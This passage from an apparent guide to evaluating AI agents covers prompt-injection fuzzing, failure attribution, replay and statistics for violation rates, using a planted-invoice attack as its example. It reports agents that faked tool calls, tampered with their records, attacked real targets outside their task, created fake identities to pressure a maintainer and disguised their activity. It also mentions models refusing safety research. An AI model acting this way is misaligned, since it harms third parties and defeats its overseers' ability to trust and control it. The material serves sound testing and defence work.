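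Finding faults in the tools requires different methods. ToFu can check each tool in about a minute and doesn't require paying for a model at every call, so it makes sense to run it first and fix what it finds. ChainFuzzer costs more, but it can show that the assistant carries a stranger's data from one tool to a dangerous operation in another.

None of these will show what the assistant does when an honest employee makes an ambiguous request. To test this, the company needs generated scenarios like SIRAJ's, and people to check that each scenario is possible and that its criterion is fair. If the company already has a benchmark, SafeAudit's uncovered rate is designed to help decide whether to extend it.

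A covering array is the right choice when the company can list the conditions that matter and has to show that it tested every pair of them. Nobody seems to have measured how many violations such an array would find in a real agent compared with the same number of random tests.

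## What a failing trace establishes

Whichever testing method a company chooses, each violation it finds comes as a trace, and people use traces to support both weak and strong claims. A trace of one wrong payment can show that the payment happened, but without more evidence it can't show that the assistant would do the same in real use, let alone that it meant to.

Take the earlier test in which a passage planted in Harlow Paper's PDF gives a new bank account. Suppose the trace of one run has five entries:

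1. `search_email` finds the message with the invoice.
2. `read_attachment` returns the amount, £1,240, and the planted passage.
3. `pay_invoice` sends £1,240 to the account in the passage.
4. `look_up_supplier` returns a different account.
5. The assistant writes that it has paid Harlow Paper.

| Claim | Extra premise it needs |
|---|---|
| The assistant paid the wrong account in this run | The trace and the oracle are accurate |
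| This version of the assistant does so at some rate | Repeated runs use the same set-up |
| The planted passage caused the payment | The assistant would pay wrongly less often without the passage |
| A particular step or component is to blame | Correcting that step alone would have prevented the payment |
| The deployed assistant would do it | The differences between the test and real use don't matter |
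| The assistant is disposed to do it, or meant to | The behaviour persists across situations, and simpler explanations fail |

The claims are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, but a company can establish some of them without establishing every weaker one. For example, it could estimate how often the deployed assistant will pay the wrong account without knowing which step causes the error.

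### What happened in this run

The first four entries come from the harness, which ran the tools. The last is text the model wrote, which is much weaker evidence. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that outside investigators found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, and that about one agent in five researched how to tamper with its own records.

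A tester should therefore compare the trace with a record that the agent can't change, such as the bank's list of payments. If that list shows £1,240 going to the attacker's account, this version of the assistant can make the mistake. Sometimes that is all the company needs to know. If `pay_invoice` accepts any account, for example, the company can add a check without knowing how often the assistant would pay the wrong one.

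### How often it happens

One failing run shows only that the violation rate is above zero. The search that produced the trace can also make the violation look more common than it is. Suppose a fuzzer tries 100 texts once each, and each has a 1% chance of redirecting the payment. There is a 63% chance that at least one of them will redirect it. The tester would then have a failing trace from a text that redirects the payment in only 1% of runs.

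To estimate the failure rate, the tester has to repeat the test case under the same conditions. The original run doesn't count because the tester picked it for its outcome. If the assistant pays the wrong account in 20 of 200 new runs, its failure rate on this test case is about 10%, give or take four points.

### Whether the planted passage caused it

The assistant might have paid the wrong account even without the passage, for instance by misreading a digit. To find out, the tester needs otherwise identical runs without the passage.

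*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) automates this comparison. The program runs an agent on its real tools and stores every response. It then runs the agent again with the stored responses but changes one of them, for example to a timeout, an out-of-date value or a planted instruction. If the agent makes a call that has no stored response, that call goes to the real tool. A third run can repeat the same fault with a fix in place.

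The best of five agents passed 105 of the 120 scenarios and the worst passed 77. Retrying failed calls raised the worst agent's success rate on timeout errors from as low as 30% to 100%. No fix helped much with out-of-date data, which the agent still handled correctly in three or four cases out of ten.

Mazumder and Lia attribute any difference between the two runs to the changed response. This is valid only if the agent would otherwise have behaved the same way both times. Suppose the assistant pays the wrong account in 10% of runs, with or without the passage. A passing run without the passage will still be followed by a failing run with it 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1), and the failure will be wrongly attributed to the passage. Similarly, an agent that fails half the time will pass half the time after a fix that does nothing.

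Running both versions many times solves this problem. Suppose the assistant pays wrongly in 10% of runs with the passage and 2% without it. The passage then raises the failure rate by eight percentage points. If it never prevents a wrong payment, it caused about four in five of the failures in runs that included it. The original trace could still be one of the failures that would have happened without the passage.

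Counting failing traces can't replace this kind of comparison. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) give an example from ActBench, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Of the successful attacks they could classify, 84.9% came through responses from outside services, but 84.6% of the tasks delivered their attacks that way to begin with. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, they found an odds ratio of 1.15 between services and local files, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show that either route is more dangerous.

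### Whether the agent ignored the evidence

The assistant in the invoice trace paid the new account without first checking the supplier record, which contradicted it. It read the record only after paying. Someone who skims the trace might miss that order and conclude that the assistant saw the contradiction and paid anyway.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this distinction matters by planting four kinds of false information in simulated service desks for a shop and an airline. One fault moved a trip's return date earlier, another changed the type of a payment method, and a third changed an option on an ordered item, such as its colour or size. The fourth stopped a flight change from taking effect while the tool still reported success.

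Each fault had 30 test cases. For each case, He and colleagues first showed that an agent could discover the truth through ordinary tool calls before using the false information. They then ran each of five agents only on the cases whose task it had already solved without the fault. The fault took effect in all but two of the 1,191 resulting runs.

For each run, the researchers recorded when contradicting evidence reached the agent and when the agent first used the affected fact. A use is a message or tool call whose content depends on the fact. A use counts as reliance if the agent treats the false information as true. In the invoice trace, the payment is both the first use and the first reliance, and the contradicting evidence arrives one step later.

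The main analysis uses one run for each agent and case.

| Fault | Runs with known timing | Evidence arrived before first use | Agent relied on the false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return date | 149 | 149 | 149 of 149 |
| Payment method | 150 | 150 | 89 of 150 |
| Item option | 91 | 40 | 47 of 58 |
| Flight change that failed | 141 | 57 | 101 of 141 |

(The item-option result leaves out control cases and runs that He and colleagues could not classify.)

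In the return-date runs, the false date conflicted with the outbound flight in the same record. The agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs anyway, so for this fault it is fair to say that they had evidence of the error and didn't act on it.

In the failed flight change, agents relied on the false report of success in 101 of 141 runs (72%). The agent saw the unchanged reservation in 44 of those 101 runs, but in only 17 of them did it see the reservation before it first relied on the report. The split below combines these figures with the timing for each agent.

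| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Relied on the false success |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the result | 57 | 17 (30%) |
| Afterwards | 27 | 27 (100%) |
| Never | 57 | 57 (100%) |

The last two rows are unsurprising, because an agent that hasn't checked has no reason to doubt a report of success. Only the 30% measures how often agents relied on the false report despite having the evidence. It doesn't show that seeing the evidence early prevents mistakes, because agents that check early may be more careful in other ways.

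The split also changes how the agents compare. DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied on the false success in all 30 of its runs, but it never looked at the reservation, so the test doesn't show how it handles contradicting evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna looked at the reservation first in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false success in one.

Whether an agent checks depends partly on the interface. With a cue to read the reservation back, agents saw the evidence in time in 54 of 115 runs and relied on the false success in 76. When He and colleagues removed the cue, agents saw the evidence in time in none of the runs and relied on the false success in all 115. Repeating a case with the same agent also changed the timing in 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs.

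The right fix for the invoice assistant depends on how it failed. If the assistant pays before looking up the account, the harness can refuse any payment that doesn't follow a lookup. If the assistant looks up the account, finds a mismatch and pays anyway, that rule won't help, and the company needs a tool that rejects the wrong account or a model that handles conflicts better.

After the mistake, an agent may or may not revise its false belief. In 27 runs, the agent saw the unchanged reservation too late, and in 26 of them it no longer treated the flight change as successful by the end. In another 17, it saw the reservation in time but still made the mistake, and in 14 of those it continued to treat the change as successful. He et al. distinguish preventing an error, revising a false belief and repairing the damage. If the invoice assistant noticed the mismatch in step 4 and told the employee,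 it would have revised its belief, but the money would still be gone.

### Which step or component is to blame

The failure in the invoice trace has several possible causes. The model trusted the passage and didn't look up the supplier before paying, the payment tool accepted an account that wasn't on file, and the company gave the assistant a tool that can pay anyone.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later component is supposed to catch the mistake, the decisive step is the point where that component fails to catch it. Applying this definition here requires knowing the company's design, because the trace's five entries are consistent with two answers. The decisive step is the tool's failure to stop the payment if `pay_invoice` is supposed to reject unknown accounts, and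 the model's decision to pay if it is not.

The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed traces from three agent systems. Human experts labelled each trace with the component responsible for the failure and the decisive step. When they worked independently, they agreed fairly well, scoring 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They settled the uncertain cases together.

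Automated methods identified the component responsible for a failure much more often than the step where it occurred. An agent that could search the full trace named the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. It found the right step in only about 17% of cases without the component's inputs and the system description. Rerunning the system to check possible causes raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

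Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) gave 218 of these traces to five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models named the right step in 9.6% to 24.3% of cases. But Zhu and Pu shortened each long request to 3,000 characters and used a different method, so the lower scores don't show that the newer models are worse.

Zhu and Pu know the true origin of the failures in their benchmark because they plant it. A component picks a valid reference to the wrong record, several normal steps follow, and a later tool updates that record. A final check then reports the mismatch. An invoice system could fail in the same way if an early step chose the Harlow Paper in Bristol instead of the one in Leeds and every later step worked correctly.

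With the full trace, the models named the right step in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases. Zhu and Pu then reduced the traces to the kinds of fields standard monitoring formats keep, such as the tools used, the order of events and whether each step succeeded. The models still detected almost every failure, but none named the right step in more than 0.5% of cases. They nearly always named the visible symptom, the update to the wrong record. When Zhu and Pu removed only the content of the component's choices, every model's accuracy at naming the step fell to zero.

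They also built pairs of traces that looked identical to the model but had different origins, so the only justified answer was that the evidence was insufficient. On the more detailed pairs, Claude Opus 5 still named a single origin in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4% and GPT-5.5 in 87.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named one every time. Telling the models to rule out other origins before answering lowered the first three rates to 0%, 13.9% and 38.9%, but had no effect on DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Qwen 3.7 Max. When the evidence was sufficient, the same instruction raised the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer from 24.3% to 34.0%.

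He and colleagues found a similar weakness in SSCBench. In 51% of cases, the best automated method found the exact step where an agent first relied on false information. The three human reviewers agreed on the exact step in 84 of the 86 cases where all of them located one. The same method reported reliance in 16 of 30 runs where the agent had received false information but had not relied on it. A planted fault is easy to notice, and the judges often mistook its presence for a mistake by the agent.

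### Replaying a run with one change

Reading a trace can suggest which step to blame, but testing that suggestion requires changing the step and running the agent again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames something in an agent's history should provide evidence from this kind of test. The tester freezes the run partway through, changes only what the agent sees of its history, and then lets the run continue.

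They name four kinds of change. For the invoice trace, the tester could freeze the run just before step 3 and make each change.

| Change | In the invoice test |
|---|---|
| Correct the history | Replace the new account with the one on file |
| Change the source | Keep the wording but attribute it to the employee instead of the PDF |
| Use a placebo | Replace the passage with a harmless one of the same length |
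| Insert an error | Add the passage to a run that didn't have it |

If the assistant pays wrongly just as often with the placebo, the passage's content isn't the cause. If it pays wrongly far more often when the employee gives the new account, it treats the two sources differently. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, changing only the stated source of a wrong claim shifted models' correction rates by 23 to 93 percentage points.

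The freezing point matters because the money is gone after step 3. A history corrected after that would no longer match the bank balance, and the assistant would face a situation that could not have arisen.

The restored run must also match the original, which can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment and restored each one five times. They used a fixed program in place of the model, so any difference had to come from the environment. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

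The cause was the random number generator that decided which tool calls would fail. The saved state didn't include the generator's position, so the restored copies received different failures than the original run did. Saving the position removed every difference. Neither comparing the copies with one another nor checking the final score, which was the same in every run, would have revealed the fault.

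In the invoice test, the bank's server could time out in the original run but not in the replay. The tester might then attribute the replay's outcome to the corrected history when the server caused it.

*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) shows that the share of runs a tester can replay depends on what has to match. Liu and Lu replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, by rerunning the recorded code without a model. They first used the recorded settings, then tried resetting the random number generator before every step.

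| What had to match the original | Settings on record | Generator reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the mismatches in the top row were differences in login tokens. These had little effect on the final state because the recorded code ran regardless, but a live agent reads those outputs and might react to the difference.

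Two replays can match on every check and still behave differently. In one case, two replays passed all the checks in the top row and had the same database contents. Liu and Lu then made the same password-reset call in each. The calls returned the same response but wrote different data, because the replays' random number generators were in different positions. The difference disappeared when the generators were aligned.

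Exact replay may be impossible when a company uses a model through a provider's service. The tester can then run the agent many times from the same frozen state, with and without the change, and compare the failure rates. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask testers to also rerun the unchanged history, to check that the restored runs behave like the original ones. They found no earlier study of agent failures that reported how closely the two matched.

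### Whether the deployed agent would do it

A failure rate measured in a test applies to real use only if the differences between the two don't affect it. In real use, the company might filter attachments, have a manager approve large payments, or deal with suppliers who really do change banks. The 10% rate also applies only to invoices that contain this planted passage. If the company pays 20,000 invoices a year and one in 10,000 contains such a passage, it should expect 0.2 wrong payments a year, or one every five years. An attacker who sends more of these invoices or finds a more effective passage would raise that figure.

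Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, show the same problem with more serious actions. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI gave models a security task in a simulated network. Some models carried out supply-chain attacks on targets outside the task's scope, planting malicious code in software that others use. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

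AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. It says the main limitation is that the model may have recognised the simulation. The simulation also had no human supervisor, who might have refused when GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to attack. The model often asked, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval.

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet. AISI ran seven models on a security challenge, 122 runs in total, with internet access on and the filters off. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

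The agents in these runs sent real messages to real people, so one objection to simulated tests doesn't apply. But the runs don't give a rate for deployed agents. The overall figure of 10 in 122, or 8%, combines seven models with very different results. Nine of the ten came from the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a rate of 21%. The other came from the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, and there were none in the 44 runs of the remaining five models.

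The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used, so one run made others more likely to go wrong. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from a single line of activity by one agent. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits, but agents also broke those limits in runs without this mistake.

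AISI therefore says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions. The incident is strong evidence that Mythos 5 can behave this way with an open internet connection, but a company that uses the model with filters on and a narrow set of tools would need to test its own set-up.

### Whether the agent is disposed to do it, or meant to

The invoice trace doesn't support attributing either a disposition or an intention to the assistant. A disposition is a tendency that holds across a range of situations, and one run can't show a tendency. Attributing an intention is a stronger claim, because it means that the assistant acted in order to bring about the result and understood what it was doing. The assistant may instead have mistaken the passage for a genuine change of account.

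AISI's incident gives more reason to suspect a disposition. When someone challenged the malicious code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. A single slip would not explain why it changed its methods to keep pursuing the same result.

AISI later tested one innocent explanation, that Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the target was part of the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the researchers restarted the model from a summary of its actions, edited to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. The rate of attacks did not fall. The model sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out. When it was wrong about whether a target was real, it always called a real target simulated.

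Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend this kind of experiment, which changes the history and measures what the agent does next. The result is evidence against the explanation that the model simply lacked information. But the model often concluded that the target was simulated despite the edited summary, so the edit may not have changed what it treated as true. The summary also placed the model partway through an attack, so the result shows a tendency to continue an attack, which could be stronger than any tendency to begin one.

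There are also reasons not to read much into the incident. AISI says that the agent acted to complete its task and that deception was a by-product. Nobody had told it to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher did not want. On this view, the agent has no wish to harm anyone, and the fault lies in the goal and its missing limits.

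That explanation is compatible with a disposition, because an agent that reliably deceives people when deception helps with a hard task has a dangerous tendency, whatever it wants. But the explanation weakens the claim that Mythos 5 meant to cause harm for its own sake. Anthropic takes a position between the two, saying that the failures aren't necessarily specific to cyber incidents and reflect wider problems with the model's conduct in evaluations.

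The agent's written reasoning can't settle whether it intended harm. METR, a research group that helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, used AI models to analyse the agents' transcripts. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, as saying that this analysis was "very credulous" and that the agents' reasoning often swayed it. An agent's statement that a target is simulated is weak evidence of good faith. Its statement that an attack is harmful is also weak evidence of malice, because in AISI's follow-up such statements had little connection with what the model did.

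Researchers can also test for a disposition instead of inferring it from an incident. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models the role of coding assistant in an AI laboratory and checked whether they would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with such research. The study covered one kind of misconduct and different models from the AISI incident, so its results neither confirm nor contradict a tendency in Mythos 5.

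The company could show the invoice assistant the supplier record before it pays, tell it that the passage came from a stranger, and have the bank reject the new account. If the assistant then stops or asks the employee, the original payment was probably a failure to check. If it looks for another way to send the money, the company has evidence that the assistant tends to pursue the attacker's goal. The company would then need controls that work without the assistant's cooperation, even if no one can say what the assistant meant to do.

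## What repeated and clean runs establish

In the last section's example, the assistant paid the wrong account in 20 of 200 new runs with the same planted passage, so its violation rate was about 10%, give or take four points. The margin comes from the standard error of a proportion,

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

which is about 2.1 points when *p* is 0.1 and *n* is 200. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

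*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using intervals based on the central limit theorem for small samples. These intervals are least reliable when there are no violations, because the formula then gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, avoids this problem. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) used it in an experiment that planted an instruction in the output of an agent's first, second or later tool call. In 20 runs at each position, the attack succeeded 12 times at the first call (Wilson interval 39% to 78%) and never at the fourth or fifth (0% to 16% for each).

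Those clean runs may be weaker evidence than the interval suggests. The paper treats only the first three calls as part of the agent's normal sequence, so the agent may often have finished before it reached the planted text. A tester should check in the trace that the agent read the text before counting a run as clean.

### Many runs of a few test cases

Suppose the company writes ten planted passages and runs the assistant 100 times on each. The assistant pays the attacker every time with one passage and never with the other nine. That makes 100 violations in 1,000 runs, and the formula above gives 10%, plus or minus two points. But the company has tested only ten passages, and one of them works. The Wilson interval for one in ten is 2% to 40%, which is a fairer guide to how likely an eleventh passage is to work.

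Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1).

Here *n* is the number of runs per test case, and ρ measures how similar results from the same test case are, from 0 (no more similar than results from different cases) to 1 (identical). Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

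| ρ | 10 test cases, 100 runs each | 100 test cases, 10 runs each | 1,000 test cases, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 168 | 690 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 357 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The last row matches the invoice example. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the same point about related questions, where a group whose scores always agree counts as one observation. A tester can account for this by resampling whole test cases instead of single runs when calculating the margin of error, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. Even corrected margins tend to be too narrow when there are few test cases, and *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups.

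The 100 runs per passage are useful if the company cares about those ten passages in particular. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. More runs per question make both estimates more precise, but they can't remove the uncertainty about questions outside the benchmark.

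Fuzzers make this problem worse because many of the texts they generate can rely on the same trick. If the assistant ignores one rewording of a seed, it will probably ignore the rest, so a hundred rewordings provide an amount of evidence closer to that of one test case than of a hundred.

### The limit after a clean result

Suppose the assistant completes 100 independent runs without a violation. As in the first section, *n* such runs all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the violation rate *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

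(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

After 100 clean runs, the violation rate could still be as high as 3%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. Some papers give a slightly higher limit because they use a two-sided interval, with 2.5% in each tail. For 100 clean runs, that limit is 3.6%, which *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports for a set of jailbreak attempts with no successes.

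The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct limit, not the probability that this assistant's rate is below 3%. An assistant with a 3% rate will still pass about one in 21 batches of 100 runs. If a developer keeps adjusting the prompt and retesting until a batch comes out clean, and the adjustments do nothing, the chance of a clean batch within 20 tries is 62%. The limit therefore applies only if the developer also counts the batches that failed.

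The limit also depends on what share of violations the oracle catches. If a judge catches 80% of them, 100 runs without a flag limit the rate of *flagged* violations to 3% and the rate of real violations to 3% / 0.8, or 3.75%. A clean result gives no limit if the check catches nothing, as with the coffee brand's pass/fail check.

The bound also covers only the distribution that the runs came from, which is this mix of requests, planted texts and settings. An attacker who revises the planted text changes that distribution. *IterInject* (2026) attacked an agent that used the model GLM-5.1 in 248 test cases. The starting text succeeded in one case (0.4%), with a Wilson interval that ends at about 2.2%. After the search revised the text in response to the agent's behaviour, the attack succeeded in 86 cases (35%), far above the interval, which covered only the starting text.

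### An attacker who keeps trying

A low rate per attempt gives little protection if attempts cost the attacker almost nothing. With a 0.3% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The match with the clean-run limit follows from the arithmetic. A thousand clean runs can't rule out a violation rate as high as 0.3%, and at that rate an attacker with a thousand attempts will probably succeed. In general, *n* clean runs can't rule out a 95% chance of at least one violation in the next *n*. This chance isn't a forecast, because it assumes the highest violation rate that the test can't rule out.

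In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which includes an experiment on repeated attempts. It tested an agent in AgentDojo using the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. The attacker had five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25.

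If every attack had had the same 57% chance of success on each try, practically all would have succeeded within 25 tries. Only 80% did, which suggests that some attacks succeeded easily while others had almost no chance. CAISI recommends reporting results for each goal separately, partly for this reason and partly because a stolen database does more harm than an unwanted email.

Unequal chances also weaken the calculation for 1,000 attempts. Suppose one test case in ten has a 3% success rate and the other nine can't fail. The average is still 0.3%, but 1,000 attempts at each case will break only the one in ten. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for this by giving each request its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. The expected share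 of requests broken within *N* attempts is then

1 − B(α, β + *N*) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. With α = 0.03 and β = 9.97, the average rate per attempt is 0.3%, but the share broken within 1,000 attempts is only 13%.

That model can also fail. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, some harmful requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, some rarely, and many never in 100 attempts. Neither a single beta curve nor a version that allowed some requests a success rate of exactly zero could fit this pattern, so the paper draws no conclusions beyond 100 attempts. Testers who need to know the results of 1,000 attempts may have to run them all.

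Repeating an attack is also less effective than improving it. In the same tests, CAISI and the UK's AISI wrote new attacks using some of AgentDojo's Workspace tasks and tried them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

Later official work used many more attempts. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) covers a public contest in which more than 400 people attacked agents built on 13 models and succeeded at least once against every model. The underlying paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), reports 8,648 successes in over 271,000 attempts, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model.

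At an attack success rate of 0.5%, 100 independent runs would all be clean 61% of the time, so a small test could easily have cleared the most resistant model. But the contest's rates don't transfer directly to real use. Contestants could see the whole conversation, which an attacker emailing an invoice can't, and a success required the agent to hide the attack as well as carry it out. Their attempts also weren't independent, because people learn from failures and reuse what works.

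For the invoice assistant, the relevant number of attempts is how many an attacker can make before someone notices. A company that blocks a sender after one suspicious invoice faces a different risk from one that lets the same sender try every day.

### Pass, fail and inconclusive

Developers also repeat tests to check whether an update has made an agent worse, which software testers call regression testing. With the AgentAssay framework, the developer sets a minimum pass rate, and the framework calculates a Wilson interval for the agent's true pass rate. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the minimum, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

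Suppose the minimum pass rate is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its runs. The confidence interval starts at 79% after 50 runs and at 83% after 100, so the verdict is inconclusive in both cases. After 200 runs, the interval starts just above 85% and the agent passes. Safety tests need higher minimums. With a minimum of 99%, an agent that never commits a violation needs 381 runs to pass.

Bhardwaj uses a different rule to compare an old version with a new one. The new version fails if its pass rate is significantly lower and the drop is at least as large as a threshold the developer set in advance. It passes if the drop is not significant and there were enough runs to detect one of that size. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Without the requirement for enough runs, a developer could pass any update by testing it only a few times. Bhardwaj's formula requires 215 runs of each version for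 a 90% chance of detecting a fall in pass rate from 90% to 80%.

AgentAssay saves runs mainly by checking the evidence after every run and stopping once it is strong enough to decide. The method, called the sequential probability ratio test, dates from the 1940s. Suppose the developer wants to distinguish a pass rate of 90% from one of 80%, with a 5% chance of failing a good agent and a 10% chance of passing a bad one. A score starts at zero. Each passing run lowers it by 0.118 and each failing run raises it by 0.693. The agent passes when the score reaches −2.25 and fails when it reaches 2.89, so 20 straight passes or five straight failures at the start end the test. If the true rate is 90%, the test takes a little over 50 runs on average, compared with about 100 for a test with a fixed number of runs.

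In Bhardwaj's experiment, the sequential test stopped after an average of 22 runs, 78% fewer than a fixed 100. Because the agents passed every run, the test reached a "pass" verdict as quickly as it could, and it had no fall in the pass rate to detect. The reduction would be smaller for an agent whose pass rate was near the minimum. Testing for rare violations also takes more runs. Distinguishing a violation rate of 0.1% from 1%, with the same error rates, takes 249 consecutive clean runs, and a single violation roughly doubles the number needed.

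A second saving comes from comparing "fingerprints", which summarise each trace in 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool and how much the run cost. Fingerprints detected changes in behaviour in 86% of comparisons (79% elsewhere in the paper), while pass/fail results detected none. A change in behaviour is not necessarily a fault. For example, an assistant that starts checking the supplier record twice would have a new fingerprint but might be safer.

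Bhardwaj also reports a saving of 100% from analysing stored traces instead of running the agent. This works for checking old runs against a new rule, but he acknowledges that it can't show whether a new version is worse, because the new version has no stored traces yet. His method also assumes independent runs with a constant pass rate, and he did not test it against attackers.

### When to stop testing

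A developer can use the sequential test to decide when to stop measuring one rate, but a fuzzer searching for new failures has no such endpoint. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, asks what assurance a fuzzing campaign gives if it finds no bugs, and when it is safe to stop.

Testers often plot the number of distinct behaviours found against the number of runs. The curve usually rises quickly and then flattens. *STADS* (2018) treats this as a problem from ecology, in which each new behaviour is like a new species in a survey. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next run will reveal something new:

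behaviours seen exactly once / total runs.

If 500 runs of the invoice assistant produce ten sequences of tool calls that each appear only once, the chance that the next run produces a new sequence is about 2%. *STADS* also gives a cruder estimate of this chance, 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of inputs since the last discovery.

Barakat explains in *Towards the absence of bugs* that when a campaign has found no errors, fuzzing researchers use the Good–Turing figure as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. The reasoning is that an error would be one kind of new behaviour, so it can't be more likely than all new behaviour together. This holds only if the tester's categories separate violations from normal behaviour. If the categories are sequences of tool names, for example, the bound wouldn't cover a payment to an attacker through the usual four tools, because that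 sequence isn't new.

The Good–Turing estimate can also be too optimistic in short campaigns. If the assistant makes the same four calls in all 100 runs, no sequence appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero. In that case, the clean-run limit of 3% is safer to report.

The estimate also assumes that every input comes from the same distribution, but a greybox fuzzer uses feedback to keep promising inputs and build on them. The chance of finding a particular error therefore rises as the campaign goes on, so an estimate from early runs can understate what later ones will find. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* and propose estimators that allow for it. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues report that the bias still prevents accurate estimates of how much code a fuzzer could eventually reach. VeriGrey should have the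 same problem, because it keeps texts that produce new tool calls.

A simple policy is to stop testing when discoveries become too rare to justify continuing. Böhme and colleagues give the example of fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. This is a reasonable stopping rule, but it doesn't show that the agent is safe. The discovery curve can flatten because the search has stopped producing useful new tests, even though many failures remain. AgentVigil's curve did this when it started from AgentDojo's handcrafted texts.

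Some failures can't be found by a particular search, however long it runs. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach, and that no method can decide in general which code is reachable. Likewise, a fuzzer that changes only the text of emails will never find a failure that depends on a false entry in the supplier records. Once its curve has flattened, the company will probably learn more if the next thousand runs vary the supplier records instead of the emails.
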